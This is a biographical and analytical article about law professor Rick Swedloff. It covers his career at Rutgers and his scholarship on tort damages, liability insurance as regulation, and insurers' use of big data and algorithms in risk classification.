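# Rick Swedloff: career and work on insurance law, big data and artificial intelligence

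## Education, legal practice and posts at Rutgers

Rick Swedloff is a professor of law at Rutgers Law School in Camden, New Jersey. He writes on insurance law, regulation, and access to the liability system, the courts and insurers through which injured people seek compensation. Readers interested in AI regulation are most likely to come across two of his articles. *Risk Classification’s Big Data (R)evolution* (Swedloff, 2014) examines what happens when insurers set prices by running algorithms over big data, the large, unstructured data sets that come from purchases, searches, social media and sensors. *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (Swedloff, 2020) also covers AI in policy design, sales advice and claims handling. Until then, legal scholars writing about algorithmic justice had mostly studied information platforms, criminal justice and employment. Insurance is a useful addition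 because insurers have always sorted people by predicted loss, and American states already have laws about how they may do it.

### Training and practice

Swedloff's curriculum vitae, which is undated but has entries up to 2020, lists a B.A. in the Growth and Structure of Cities, an urban-studies major, from Haverford College in 1994 and a J.D. from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000. At Penn he was an articles editor of the Journal of Constitutional Law and reached the final of the Keedy Cup moot court competition, according to his entry in Rutgers University's 2014–2016 catalog. He spent one summer at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers and another in the Civil Division of the Department of Justice, both in Washington.

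Swedloff then worked as a law clerk, researching and drafting for two federal judges. He clerked in 2000–2001 for Roderick McKelvie, a trial judge in Delaware, and in 2001–2002 for Walter Stapleton, a judge on the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

From 2002 to 2006 he was a litigation associate in the Philadelphia office of Dechert, a large commercial law firm, where he worked on complex commercial, tort and insurance disputes (a tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages). This was his first recorded work on insurance, and he kept a practical interest in the subject in his later scholarship. He told a Rutgers interviewer some years later that he was "more interested in how the world does work" than in how it might.

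Swedloff left practice for Temple University's law school in Philadelphia, where he was the Honorable Abraham L. Freedman Fellow and a lecturer from 2006 to 2008. He taught advanced civil procedure and legal research and writing, and in 2008 he completed an LL.M. (a postgraduate law degree) in legal education. His first three academic articles came out the same year.

### The Rutgers posts

Rutgers hired Swedloff as a visiting associate professor in 2008. He became an assistant professor in 2010, an associate professor in 2013 and a full professor in 2016. The university's catalog lists 2008 as the year he joined the faculty, so it counts his two years as a visitor.

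Rutgers merged its two law schools in 2015, during Swedloff's time there. The schools, one in Newark with roots going back to 1908 and one in Camden founded in 1950, had been autonomous since 1967. The American Bar Association, which accredits American law schools, approved the merger that summer, and Rutgers's president announced it on August 3 in Rutgers University's *Introducing the New Rutgers Law School* (2015). The merged school was a single academic unit but kept both locations, 90 miles apart. Rutgers University's *American Bar Association Approves Merger Creating Rutgers Law School* describes video-linked classrooms, one application for all students, and two co-deans, each answering to the chancellor of a different campus. The two student-run law reviews also merged to form the *Rutgers University Law Review*, and Swedloff became its faculty advisor in 2015. Camden was the smaller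 location, with 414 students to Newark's 747 at the start of 2019, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Rutgers Law School dean sees herself as an academic activist* (2019).

In 2019 Swedloff became vice dean for the Camden location, a mostly internal post ranking just below the dean. When Kimberly Mutcherson took the post in July 2015, Rutgers University's *Rutgers Law–Camden Appoints Kimberly Mutcherson as New Vice Dean* listed its duties as overseeing academic affairs for a location of about 500 full- and part-time students and working with the faculty on scheduling and academic policy. The policy work included writing common rules for the two schools then about to merge. Mutcherson became co-dean in January 2019, which probably created the vacancy. By then Swedloff had done a good deal of committee work, including a year as chair of appointments and a place on the search committee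 for a co-dean in 2017–2018.

His term as vice dean lasted about two years. The 2019–2021 catalog of Rutgers University lists him as vice dean, and he still used the title in the author's note to the article he published in June 2020. In the 2021–2023 catalog, Rutgers University's *Rick Swedloff* lists him only as a professor of law, and Rutgers University's *Stacy Hawkins* lists Hawkins as vice dean in Camden. Neither catalog dates the handover, and his own curriculum vitae lists the term as current. However, Hawkins (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates her term from July 2021 to June 2023, so Swedloff's must have ended by July 2021. Arthur Laby followed Hawkins. By then Rutgers had replaced the co-deans with a single dean for both locations, as Rutgers University's *Dean of Rutgers Law School* (2022) describes. Each location also had a vice dean and an associate dean for academic affairs,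 according to Rutgers Law School's announcement of Laby's appointment.

Swedloff is now a Professor of Law. The list of publications on his faculty page, Rutgers Law School's *Rick Swedloff*, ends with the 2020 article. His curriculum vitae also lists two works in progress that are not on the faculty page, *Insurance Without Cause* (with Jim Davey) and *The Myth of Libertarian Insurance*.

He regularly teaches civil procedure (the rules for conducting a lawsuit), remedies (what a court can award or order once someone has won) and law and economics. His curriculum vitae also lists insurance and a course called Artificial Intelligence and the Law. He gave talks on AI and insurance regulation in Washington in April 2018 and in Chicago that August.

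### The Center for Risk and Responsibility

While still an assistant professor, Swedloff founded the Rutgers Center for Risk and Responsibility with two colleagues, Jay Feinman and Adam Scales. Feinman had recently published *Delay, Deny, Defend*, a book about insurers that do not pay claims, and the center's first conference, on February 29, 2012, covered the law of claims practices. Swedloff argued for the center on the grounds that legal scholars paid little attention to insurance even though it is everywhere in American life. In Rutgers's announcement, he said that banks would not finance homes without insurance and that the country had only one other center for insurance law.

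The founders planned an annual workshop, where insurance scholars discuss unfinished work, and an annual conference that also brings in practicing lawyers, industry executives and officials. The program has since widened, and the Rutgers Center for Risk and Responsibility now lists research on homeowners, flood and professional liability insurance, on claim practices, and on artificial intelligence and insurance. The three founders still co-direct it.

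The center also does work for the public, in which it fairly clearly sympathizes with policyholders. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that it had begun a two-year project on homeowners insurance with United Policyholders, a consumer group, comparing state laws to see whether buyers get essential protections. In April 2020 the center turned to the pandemic. Businesses that had closed were claiming under policies that cover lost income, insurers were refusing to pay, and several state legislatures were considering bills to make them pay, even retroactively. The co-directors were cautious about those bills, according to Practice Source's *Rutgers Law School Research Center Examines Insurance Crisis Caused by COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Feinman understood why legislators would turn to insurance to help businesses, and Scales warned that with insurance "things aren’t that simple."

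Since 2015 Swedloff has been an officer of the insurance law section of the Association of American Law Schools (AALS), the main association of law schools and their teachers. The AALS chartered the section in 1991 to circulate ideas among its members and advise the association on insurance matters. Swedloff presented work on lawyers' liability insurance to the section in 2016 and 2019. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its Restatements, which systematically summarize American law, influence court decisions. According to the institute, peers nominate candidates in confidence, a committee vets them and the Council votes. His member profile on the institute's site, *Rick Swedloff*, has no election date. His curriculum vitae does not mention the membership, which suggests that he was elected after 2020, though he may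 have left it out.

### How insurers price risk

In his articles on big data and AI, Swedloff assumes some knowledge of how insurance pricing works. An insurer starts with underwriting, in which it decides whether to cover an applicant, on what terms and at what price. It sets the price through risk classification, which means sorting policyholders into groups by expected loss and charging each group a different price. Swedloff explains in the 2020 article that insurers sort applicants using both their features, such as age, health or smoking, and their experience, meaning their past losses. The insurer compares both with its own past losses across the population at large.

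Suppose 1,000 shopkeepers are thinking of insuring against a fire that would cost $100,000. In 800 of the shops, the chance of a fire in any year is 0.2 percent, so the expected loss is $200. The other 200 shops have old wiring, a 1.2 percent chance of fire and an expected loss of $1,200. Expected claims for the whole group are 800 × $200 + 200 × $1,200 = $400,000, so an insurer that cannot tell the shops apart has to charge everyone $400, ignoring its expenses and profit.

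That is twice the expected claims of a safe shop. Some owners of safe shops will pay it anyway, because a fire would ruin them. But if half of them decline, the insurer is left with 400 safe shops and 200 risky ones, with expected claims of $320,000 and premiums of only $240,000. To break even, it has to raise the price to about $533, and more safe shops leave. If they all leave, the price reaches $1,200. This is adverse selection, the tendency of people at high risk to buy insurance while people at low risk stay out.

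Classification stops the slide because an insurer that inspects the wiring can charge safe shops $200 and shops with old wiring $1,200, so the safe shops have no reason to leave. An insurer can also use classification to hurt its rivals. If one company offers the safe shops cover at $250 while another still charges everyone $400, the first attracts the safe shops and makes $50 on each, while the second keeps the shops with old wiring and loses $800 on each. Swedloff lists this skimming of good risks as one of the attractions of AI for insurers, because an insurer that predicts losses slightly better than its competitors gets the better customers.

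Economists disagree about how often adverse selection does serious damage. Swedloff cites Peter Siegelman, who has called it an exaggerated threat, and David Hemenway, who pointed out that cautious people may be the most eager to buy insurance. The disagreement matters for law because banning insurers from using a trait forces them to charge the same premium for different risks. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, argued that three things explain much of the variation in what American states forbid: how well a trait predicts losses, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how far people regard discrimination on that trait as illicit. If Siegelman is right, many bans do less damage than insurers fear.

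Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises after the sale. It is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. A $100 yearly inspection, for example, might cut the chance of fire in a badly wired shop from 1.2 to 0.9 percent, lowering the expected loss by $300. An uninsured owner has good reason to pay for it. An owner with full cover at a fixed premium probably won't, because the $300 saving would go to the insurer. If the insurer charges inspected shops $900 instead of $1,200, the owner comes out $200 ahead after paying for the inspection, and so has a reason to get one. Homeowners insurers do the same when they give discounts for smoke detectors and security systems, an example Swedloff used in a profile by Rutgers University. He notes in the 2020 article that a higher price can change behavior only where the policyholder controls the trait behind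 it, which is not the case with age.

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people who sue. It works on the same arithmetic as fire insurance, except that the loss is a court judgment or a settlement. A fully insured surgeon or driver who is careless puts other people at risk, and the insurer has a financial reason to watch how the policyholder behaves because it will have to pay. The injured person also has a stake in the policy, since few defendants could pay a large award themselves. When the center opened, Swedloff argued that most tort victims would be unwilling to sue without insurance money.

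## Tort damages and liability insurance as a form of regulation

Most of Swedloff's articles before 2020 are about torts and the insurance that pays for them. Some cover which injured people get compensation, and for what. Others, which he wrote with Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, are about how insurers affect the conduct of the people and firms they insure.

### Injuries without an insured defendant

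In *Uncompensated Torts* (2012), Swedloff imagines three brothers walking past a house in winter. Lightning strikes the first, the second slips on ice that the owner carelessly left on the path, and the owner hits the third with a shovel. All three are badly hurt. The first brother has nobody to sue. The second can sue for negligence, and the owner's liability insurance will probably pay. The third has the most serious complaint but will probably collect nothing.

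American law limits what a winning plaintiff can take. Federal law protects at least three-quarters of a defendant's disposable pay, and state laws often protect home equity and cars. Liability insurance gives plaintiffs another source of payment in negligence cases, but policies exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. Even if an insurer offered to cover those injuries, many courts might refuse to enforce the policy because they think wrongdoers should bear the cost themselves. Injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so they have little reason to take intentional injury cases. One lawyer Swedloff quotes looked at the defendant's ability to pay before anything else.

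He puts the losses of these victims at more than $460 billion a year, using crime as a stand-in for intentional torts. The figure comes from a 1996 study for the Department of Justice, which Mark Cohen, one of its researchers, updated in 2005. About $355 billion of it is for noneconomic losses such as pain, suffering and lost enjoyment of life. That part is uncertain because, for nonfatal injuries, the researchers extrapolated from jury awards and settlements in only about 2,000 cases to crime victims across the country. They also counted drunk driving, which is rarely an intentional tort. The problem is still large, because the economic losses alone come to about $105 billion a year.

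Lawyers have found some ways around the exclusion. They may plead that the owner swung the shovel carelessly, which can oblige the insurer to defend the case and give it a reason to settle. They may also sue a parent, a spouse or a bar owner for failing to prevent the attack. Some courts help by reading "intended" narrowly. Swedloff takes this as further evidence that a tort claim is worth little without insurance to pay it.

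He considers three remedies: compulsory liability insurance for intentional harm, larger public funds for crime victims, and a subsidized market in which people could insure their own noneconomic losses. He does not expect any of them to pass. They appeal to him partly because insurers would have a reason to lobby for crime prevention if they had to pay for assaults.

### Medicare's claim on settlements

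In *Can't Settle, Can't Sue* (2008), Swedloff looked at a change in federal law that he thought could keep even defendants with plenty of money from settling claims by older people.

His main example is Bernice Loftin, who had a hip replacement in 1993, at age 68. The artificial joint slipped and pressed on a nerve, and a second operation led to a serious infection. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger disabled people, paid $143,881.82 for her care. Loftin sued the manufacturer, which settled for $256,000 without admitting fault. Her lawyer took 40 percent, leaving her $153,600. In 2000 the government sued Loftin, her lawyer and the manufacturer to get Medicare's money back.

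The government relied on the Medicare Secondary Payer Act, which lets Medicare recover payments that another insurer should have made. No insurer had contributed to Loftin's settlement, so the government argued that the manufacturer had insured itself. If that was right, Medicare could have taken nearly all of Loftin's money, leaving her less than $10,000, or claimed double its costs from the manufacturer, whose total bill would have reached $543,763.64. The courts in Loftin's case rejected the argument, as did most courts elsewhere. In 2003 Congress added the government's position to the Act, in a small part of a bill best known for creating Medicare's prescription drug benefit.

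Swedloff uses a standard economic model to show how this affects settlements. Suppose both sides think the plaintiff has a 20 percent chance of winning $500,000, so the claim is worth $100,000 on average. Each side would spend $35,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. The defendant does better by settling for anything up to $130,000 ($100,000 + $35,000 − $5,000), and the plaintiff does better by accepting anything above $70,000 ($100,000 − $35,000 + $5,000). The $60,000 range in which they can agree equals what the two sides together save by avoiding a trial.

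Now suppose Medicare has paid $100,000 in medical bills and can demand it back once the case settles. If the defendant has to repay Medicare, it will offer at most $30,000. If the plaintiff has to, she needs at least $170,000. Splitting the repayment doesn't help, because the $100,000 claim is larger than the $60,000 gap between the most the defendant would have paid and the least the plaintiff would have accepted without it. The example slightly overstates the problem, since a plaintiff who wins at trial may also owe Medicare. Accounting for that lowers her minimum to $150,000, which is still more than the defendant would pay.

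The effect could be larger in mass torts, such as suits over a dangerous drug. Lawyers sign up hundreds or thousands of clients, try a few cases to find out what the claims are worth, and make their money by settling the rest together. Swedloff predicted that they would turn away Medicare patients or, where those patients were numerous, give up on the mass suit. The second prediction is much more speculative because it depends on how many claimants are on Medicare and how hard the government presses its rights. The regulations suggested that the government would not ask for more than the settlement.

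His solution was for Medicare to use subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a loss takes over the injured person's claim against whoever caused it. Medicare could still recover its costs, but it would have to prove its case, and defendants would not owe it money merely because they had settled. A blogger at Day on Torts recommended the article to plaintiffs' lawyers in the post *Medicare Subrogation*, asking, "do you want to have the hell scared out of you?" Swedloff also presented it at two Rand Institute for Civil Justice symposiums in 2010, according to his curriculum vitae.

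### Happiness research and damages

Courts have long found it hard to put a price on pain and suffering, and in the 2000s several legal scholars looked to psychology for help. Psychologists had found that people often regain much of their happiness after a serious injury, a process they call hedonic adaptation. They had also found that people are bad at predicting this recovery, for themselves and for others.

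The scholars drew different conclusions. Cass Sunstein argued that juries award too much because they overlook how people adapt to injuries, and proposed that experts draw up a schedule of damages instead. Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger wanted to end damages for lost enjoyment of life because they thought such awards encouraged people to see disability as a tragedy. John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur argued that delay helps lawsuits settle, because plaintiffs who have adapted feel less wronged and accept less money. An example in University of Chicago Law School's *Masur* shows why the research seemed useful. A jury would probably award more for a lost arm than for chronic migraines, yet people adapt surprisingly well to losing a limb and badly to pain that comes and goes.

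Swedloff's first reply, in *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements* (2008), was about the evidence. The early studies compared injured people with others at a single moment, so they didn't measure how happy the injured had been before. Swedloff pointed to newer work that used national surveys from Germany and Britain to follow the same people for years. Richard Lucas found no recovery in life satisfaction for up to five to seven years after people became disabled, although their distress eased. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that severely disabled people regained less than 30 percent of the happiness they had lost, and moderately disabled people about half. Bronsteen and his co-authors had cited the second study as some of the strongest evidence for adaptation, but the adaptation it found was far from a full recovery.

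People who feel happy again can still miss what they lost. Researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had ten years to live, and on average the patients said they would give up 18 months to be rid of the colostomy. Dialysis patients said they would trade more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys. Swedloff also considers a plaintiff who suffers badly for two years and then adapts completely. By then she might be willing to drop her claim for pain and suffering, but she still suffered for those two years, and a defendant who pays nothing for them has less reason to be careful next time.

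Swedloff doubted that delay would produce many cheap settlements, because a lawsuit keeps reminding the plaintiff of her injury and her lawyer tells her what the claim is worth. Some states also cap noneconomic damages. If a paralyzed plaintiff valued her suffering at $5 million in a state with a $1 million cap, she would have to adapt enough to lower that figure by more than 80 percent before it fell below what a court could award.

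In *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness* (2010), Swedloff and Peter Huang, then at Temple, responded to the wider attack on jury awards. They also argued that the critics defined noneconomic damages differently from the courts, and concluded that research on adaptation was not ready to guide policy. This is persuasive against abolishing the awards, but less so against Sunstein's complaint about their size, because a jury that expects no adaptation will still overestimate the loss from an injury to which people partly adapt.

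In 2008 Swedloff questioned whether happiness surveys were reliable at all, since finding a dime on a photocopier can change how satisfied people say they are with their lives. In *The Trouble with Happiness* (2014), he accepted that the measures were valid and reliable but objected to how scholars drew legal conclusions from them. He argued that scholars first had to say which idea of well-being the data measured. Otherwise the findings conflict, as when some studies tie money closely to well-being and others do not. Scholars also had to explain why experience should count for more than prediction or memory. Sunstein's criticism of juries assumes that an award is wrong if it differs from what the victim goes on to feel. Swedloff thought it far from clear that awards based on prediction conflict with either of the main purposes of tort law, deterring harm and making the wrongdoer put it right.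 This objection is better than the earlier one because more data would not remove it.

### Seven ways insurers regulate

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013), Baker and Swedloff examine what liability insurers do to counteract moral hazard. They describe seven activities that can work like regulation and compare their use in five fields. The table lists the seven activities and shows how each works in car insurance.

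| Activity | How it can reduce claims | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | Higher premiums for higher risks give people a reason to take care | Premiums vary with the car, mileage, accident record, safety features and driver education |
| Underwriting | The insurer can refuse bad risks, and can give safety advice while it assesses an applicant | Little or no advice before the sale |
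| Contract design | Deductibles, limits and exclusions leave part of the risk with the policyholder | Very little; the deductible does not apply to liability claims |
| Claims management | The insurer controls the defense and settlement, and learns what causes claims | Complete control |
| Loss prevention services | The insurer advises policyholders on avoiding claims | General tips on seatbelts, child seats and teenage drivers |
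| Research and education | The insurer pays for safety work that also benefits other people | Extensive |
| Engagement with public regulators | The insurer lobbies for safety rules | Extensive, including on airbags and seatbelts |

A car insurer probably influences individual drivers mainly through the premium. Baker and Swedloff cite evidence that the price of insurance affects how many teenagers drive, and they expect it to lead some buyers to choose cars that are cheaper to insure. They found few studies that measured such effects, though. The rest of the policy does little to make people careful. Drivers already have good reason to fear a crash, and those who cause more damage than their policy covers almost never pay the difference themselves. The industry has put most of its safety effort into research, education and lobbying, which can make roads safer without insurers supervising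 anyone.

Insurers do less to prevent harm in other fields. Most policies exclude intentional harm, so gun violence seldom leads to an insured claim, and insurers do almost nothing to prevent it. Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company or its executives, is a harder case for the theory because the insurers have a lot of money at stake. Baker and Sean Griffith had found that these insurers rarely gave useful advice or insisted on changes. One insurance official recalled preparing detailed recommendations for a client, which sent them back and did not want them in its files. Baker and Griffith argued that executives buy this insurance with the shareholders' money and do not want an insurer interfering.

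There is serious doubt about insurance as a regulator because insurers need customers, and customers may prefer to be left alone. One might expect lawyers to resist even more than executives, since they value their independence and are trained to argue their way around rules. A partner who brings in a lot of business may also be able to ignore the firm's risk managers.

### Lawyers' malpractice insurance

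Malpractice insurers can put pressure on law firms. Many policies exclude claims that arise when a lawyer sits on another company's board or runs a separate business. Insurers can also exclude claims that follow when a firm sues a client for unpaid fees, because clients often respond by alleging malpractice. The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, the largest mutual insurer in the field, charges a flat rate per lawyer for a policy of a given size but is more selective about whom it covers. According to Baker and Swedloff, it refused to renew 20 firms between 1992 and its 2011 annual report. A firm that this insurer considers too risky could therefore lose its cover instead of paying a higher premium, as a careless driver would.

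In *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers’ Professional Liability* (2015), Baker and Swedloff examined claims against lawyers from the early 1980s to 2013. They used figures from the largest insurer of large American law firms, an American Bar Association committee and an insurance broker's summary of large claims. The share of claims from each area of practice hardly changed over that period, at small firms or large ones. Between 64 and 70 percent of claims in the small-firm market cost less than $1,000. At large firms, the number of substantial claims per 1,000 lawyers and the average loss per claim, adjusted for inflation, both fell. Premiums per lawyer, also adjusted for inflation, had been stable since the early 1990s.

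The decline at large firms is consistent with insurers having made them more careful, but the firms could have improved on their own. Baker and Swedloff warned that the data were too limited to support confident generalizations. Insurers and firms do not have to report claims publicly, so the two used the data they could get and said further progress would require qualitative research.

Swedloff and Baker had already begun interviewing and observing people in the business. *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms*, their 2017 article, is about mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure. Members pay for one another's malpractice, so they all have an interest in how each firm is run. Swedloff described the research in Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*, along with a forthcoming article that is probably this one. He and Baker had found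 that many large firms sought advice on avoiding claims.

Swedloff explains this by the losses that insurance does not cover. A firm pays its own deductible, and a malpractice suit also gets into the trade press, where it can damage the firm's reputation and drive away clients. Firms are competitive too, and one that has more claims than its rivals wants to know what it is doing differently. Partners may also have much of their own wealth in the firm, unlike most directors and officers of large companies. An insurer or broker that knows what has gone wrong at other firms can therefore use its advice to win and keep clients.

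This partly explains why law firms accept advice that corporate executives reject. It also makes the insurer look less like a regulator, because a firm that seeks advice already wants to avoid claims and the insurer mostly provides information. The firms that most need regulation may never ask for advice.

Anthony Alfieri, a legal ethics scholar, raises a different objection, that risk management may work too well. If a central committee decides whether the firm has a conflict of interest, individual lawyers may stop thinking about the ethics of what they do and treat the rules as obstacles to get around. Baker and Swedloff took this seriously but had no firm answer in 2013. They said nobody had shown whether lawyers' ethics had changed or, if so, whether risk management or the growing commercial pressure on firms was responsible. They thought risk management might be improving lawyers' conduct,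 and hoped their interviews would help show what it did in practice.

They expected less from insurance for solo lawyers and very small firms. Their premiums are too small to pay for an inspection or tailored advice, so insurers treat them all in much the same way. Car insurers have the same problem with individual drivers, but they have extensive data on millions of customers, which they use to set prices.

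## How he came to write about big data

Swedloff wrote his first article on big data, *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution*, by invitation for a one-day symposium on big data and insurance. The University of Connecticut's law school held the symposium in Hartford on April 3, 2014, and the article came out that fall in the symposium issue of the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal* (volume 21, number 1). In his first footnote, Swedloff thanks Greg Lastowka, a Rutgers colleague who wrote on internet law, for helping to "nurture the seed of this idea."

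He does not explain there why he turned to the subject, or whether the idea or the invitation came first. Risk-based pricing was the first of the seven regulatory activities in his 2013 article with Baker, and he cites that article twice in the 2014 one, both times for the point that prices can persuade people to take care. Much of the 2014 article is about why prices based on big data may fail to do so. It probably grew out of his research on liability insurance, but that is an inference from the citations and the order of events.

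The organizers may also have shaped the topic. According to UConn School of Law's event page, *Risk Management & Compliance Conference* (2014), they put Swedloff on a panel called "Big Data, Risk Classification, and Adverse Selection" with Siegelman, the skeptic about adverse selection, and Christophe Geissler of the data science firm Quinten. Baker spoke on another panel, about health care. The keynote speaker, Connecticut attorney general George Jepsen, argued in *Big Data and Insurance Symposium* (2014) that companies could not be left to police themselves on privacy. Swedloff also tried out the paper with junior colleagues at Rutgers and, on June 19, at Virginia Tech's business school.

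### The costs of finer prices

In 2014 Swedloff thought insurers had been slow to take up big data. He saw three uses for it: finding and keeping customers, spotting fraud, and setting prices. He wrote only about pricing. Some car insurers were already basing prices on data from devices that record speed, braking and time of day. He expected that insurers could one day get the same information from phones, toll tags or sensors in the road. They might also test whether people with certain internet search habits die younger or face more liability claims.

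Swedloff thought big data was new because algorithms could search and combine messy material, such as posts and pictures, that statisticians once thought unusable. Size mattered less to him, since some of the data sets are smaller than a census. He knew that this kind of data could be unreliable and that an algorithm searching enough variables will find meaningless patterns. For the sake of argument, he assumed that insurers had good data and real correlations, so the drawbacks he describes would arise even if the predictions were right.

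Big data offers insurers the same benefits as ordinary risk classification, namely better customers, less adverse selection and some control over moral hazard. Swedloff was less sure how everyone else would benefit. Two insurers might each spend $10 million on a better model. If the models bring in cautious people who had gone without insurance, the spending does some good. But if each company only takes good customers from the other, they have spent $20 million without insuring anyone new. Neither can safely stop, because its rival would then take the best risks. Swedloff left the question of how often this happens to empirical research.

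Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, later provided some evidence in *A Note on Competition in Personal Lines Property / Casualty Insurance Markets* (2018). Birnbaum observed that insurers had gone from two or three price tiers to dozens, and in some cases tens of thousands, yet the share of drivers without insurance had barely improved nationally and mostly followed the economy. Insurers pointed to the shrinking of residual markets, which cover drivers whom ordinary insurers turn down. Birnbaum replied that these markets shrink when they become more expensive. The one in Texas covered half a million vehicles when it charged about 30 percent more than the standard rate, and enrollment fell sharply as the surcharge rose to 60 and then 100 percent. This supports Swedloff's worry about waste but does not settle the question, because even more drivers might have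 gone uninsured without the additional tiers.

Pricing risk more finely can also discourage people from doing useful things. High malpractice premiums may drive doctors out of obstetrics. People may avoid genetic tests because insurers could use the results against them. A 2008 federal law stops health insurers from doing this, but it doesn't cover companies that sell life, disability or long-term care insurance.

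Another drawback is that insurance spreads risk less widely as insurers divide their customers into smaller and more uniform groups. Safer customers subsidize riskier ones less, and some people can no longer afford cover. In the late 1980s some insurers tried to exclude battered women, who tend to need more medical care through no fault of their own. Swedloff's argument required only that an accurate price can still be unfair, so he did not try to settle which risks people deserve or control.

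Insurers can also intrude on applicants' privacy by asking about HIV status, drinking or drug use, and they can refuse to cover those who don't answer. People who need insurance to drive or buy a home therefore have little choice but to answer.

### Two new problems

All of these costs can come with any improvement in risk classification. Swedloff thought big data added two more.

First, an algorithm may raise prices for a vulnerable group without anyone intending it. It does so by finding a proxy, meaning a permitted variable or set of variables that stands in for a forbidden one such as race. Swedloff suggests that Jews may search online for the time of sundown more often than other people. An algorithm could connect those searches with Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease more common among Jews, and charge the searchers more.

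A correlation can seem unfair even when no such group is involved. Swedloff imagines an insurer discovering that fans of vampire novels take more risks. The fans could stop reading, but that would not make them any safer, so the insurer cannot argue that charging them more encourages care. It can still argue that low-risk customers should not have to subsidize them.

The second new problem is that insurers can learn personal facts without asking for them. They might find a customer's sexual orientation on Facebook, or infer a pregnancy from shopping habits, as the retailer Target had done by 2012. Swedloff's rule was that an insurer barred from asking about something should not be able to look it up or predict it either. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because an insurer could use a model to charge more to people who buy what pregnant women buy, without recording that anyone is pregnant.

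### Hidden prices and open insults

The article's most distinctive claim is that charging a group more may do less harm when nobody can see why the price is high. Swedloff separates the money that a group loses from the insult of being charged more as a group, which he calls a dignitary harm. If people know that victims of domestic violence pay higher premiums, for example, they may start to blame the victims for their medical costs. An obscure algorithm might charge the same people more without creating that impression, and the insurer itself might not know who they were.

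Swedloff compares four ways a disadvantaged group can end up paying more. The table summarizes his comparison, with examples.

| Basis of the higher price | Example | Can the price encourage care? | Stigma or insult? | Does the group pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the group | Race | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary factor linked to the group | Local crime rates | Only if the policyholder can control the factor | Yes | Yes |
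| An obvious correlation in big data | Searches for the time of sundown | No | Yes | Yes |
| An obscure correlation in big data | Buying a certain kind of paper towel | No | No | Yes |

In all four cases the insurer can argue that its prices limit adverse selection and are fairer to low-risk customers. In the last case the only objection left is that the group pays more. The strength of that objection depends on whether people should pay for their own risks or insurance should spread losses across society.

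Swedloff is right about stereotypes, because people cannot draw conclusions from a price difference they have never heard of. His claim about dignity is less convincing, because it holds only if the harm lies entirely in the message the price difference conveys. A family that pays $300 more a year because its shopping habits reveal its race has arguably been wronged, even if it never finds out.

It also works only while the pattern stays hidden. A journalist might uncover the pattern by comparing premiums across neighborhoods, and Swedloff's own remedy, having regulators check what different groups pay, would uncover it too. A state that wants to protect a group from higher prices has to find out who is paying them, and the findings could bring back the stigma. The benefit of secrecy therefore seems rather fragile, though that is no reason to leave the prices alone.

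Swedloff recognized that secrecy has drawbacks of its own. A driver who does not know that hard braking raised the premium has no reason to brake more gently. Someone whom the algorithm wrongly puts in a high-risk group may never discover the mistake. Birnbaum drew a similar contrast between two uses of monitoring devices in cars. An insurer can charge by the mile and give drivers feedback as they go, or it can run the data through a secret formula and use the resulting score to set the price. Birnbaum thought secret formulas punished people for being poor and did nothing to prevent losses. Swedloff's comparison does not account for the harm errors cause, so it probably makes hidden pricing look better than it is.

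Swedloff argued that laws against intentional discrimination would miss hidden pricing. He wanted states to consider disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group burdens that group more heavily. A 2013 federal housing rule already did this for homeowners insurance, but no equivalent covered life or car insurance. He thought regulators would also need to inspect insurers' data, source code and programmers' notes, and might offer hearings to people who believed an insurer had misused information. He was not confident that legislators would want any of this, since states had mostly not even banned open discrimination by race, religion or national origin.

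Swedloff would have let each state decide how far each type of insurance should spread risk. If a state chose to protect a group, he thought legislators should forbid insurers to place any extra burden on it. Under this very strict rule, a car insurer might have to stop charging for hard braking if members of one ethnic group braked harder on average, even though braking predicts crashes and drivers can change how they do it. He made no exception for such cases, although he could have based one on his distinction between risks that people can and cannot control.

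### Early readers

In September 2015 James Davey and Mateusz Bek, legal scholars at the University of Southampton, sent evidence to a House of Commons committee that was studying big data. In *Insurance & Big Data*, Davey and Bek (2015) quoted Swedloff's article at length on the opportunities and dangers. They added that insurers could use household sensors to check whether customers set their burglar alarms and locked their windows, and refuse claims from those who did not. They suggested that insurers might have to tell applicants what information affected their price. But they saw no sign that British insurers were yet using big data in these ways, and advised Parliament to keep watch instead of legislating at once.

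In the United States, Max Helveston of DePaul University took up the subject at greater length in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data* (2016). He identified eight interests that insurers' use of data affects: actuarial fairness (matching prices to risk), loss prevention, autonomy, non-discrimination, justice, utility maximization, privacy and good faith. Using data could advance the first two but threatens the other six. Helveston gave autonomy much more attention than Swedloff did. He feared that if cover depended on how people shop and socialize, insurers could in effect make them change how they live.

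Helveston cites Swedloff's article, thanks him for feedback and presented a draft at the insurance scholars' workshop in Camden. This is good evidence that Swedloff's work mattered to the small group of other specialists, but not much evidence either way about his influence outside it.

Swedloff had called insurers slow to adopt big data, citing a consultant's talk at the Hartford symposium. Helveston described them as adopting it aggressively, and cited industry research in which nearly half of insurers analyzed social media. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because many of Helveston's examples concern sales, advertising and fraud, while Swedloff was writing about prices.

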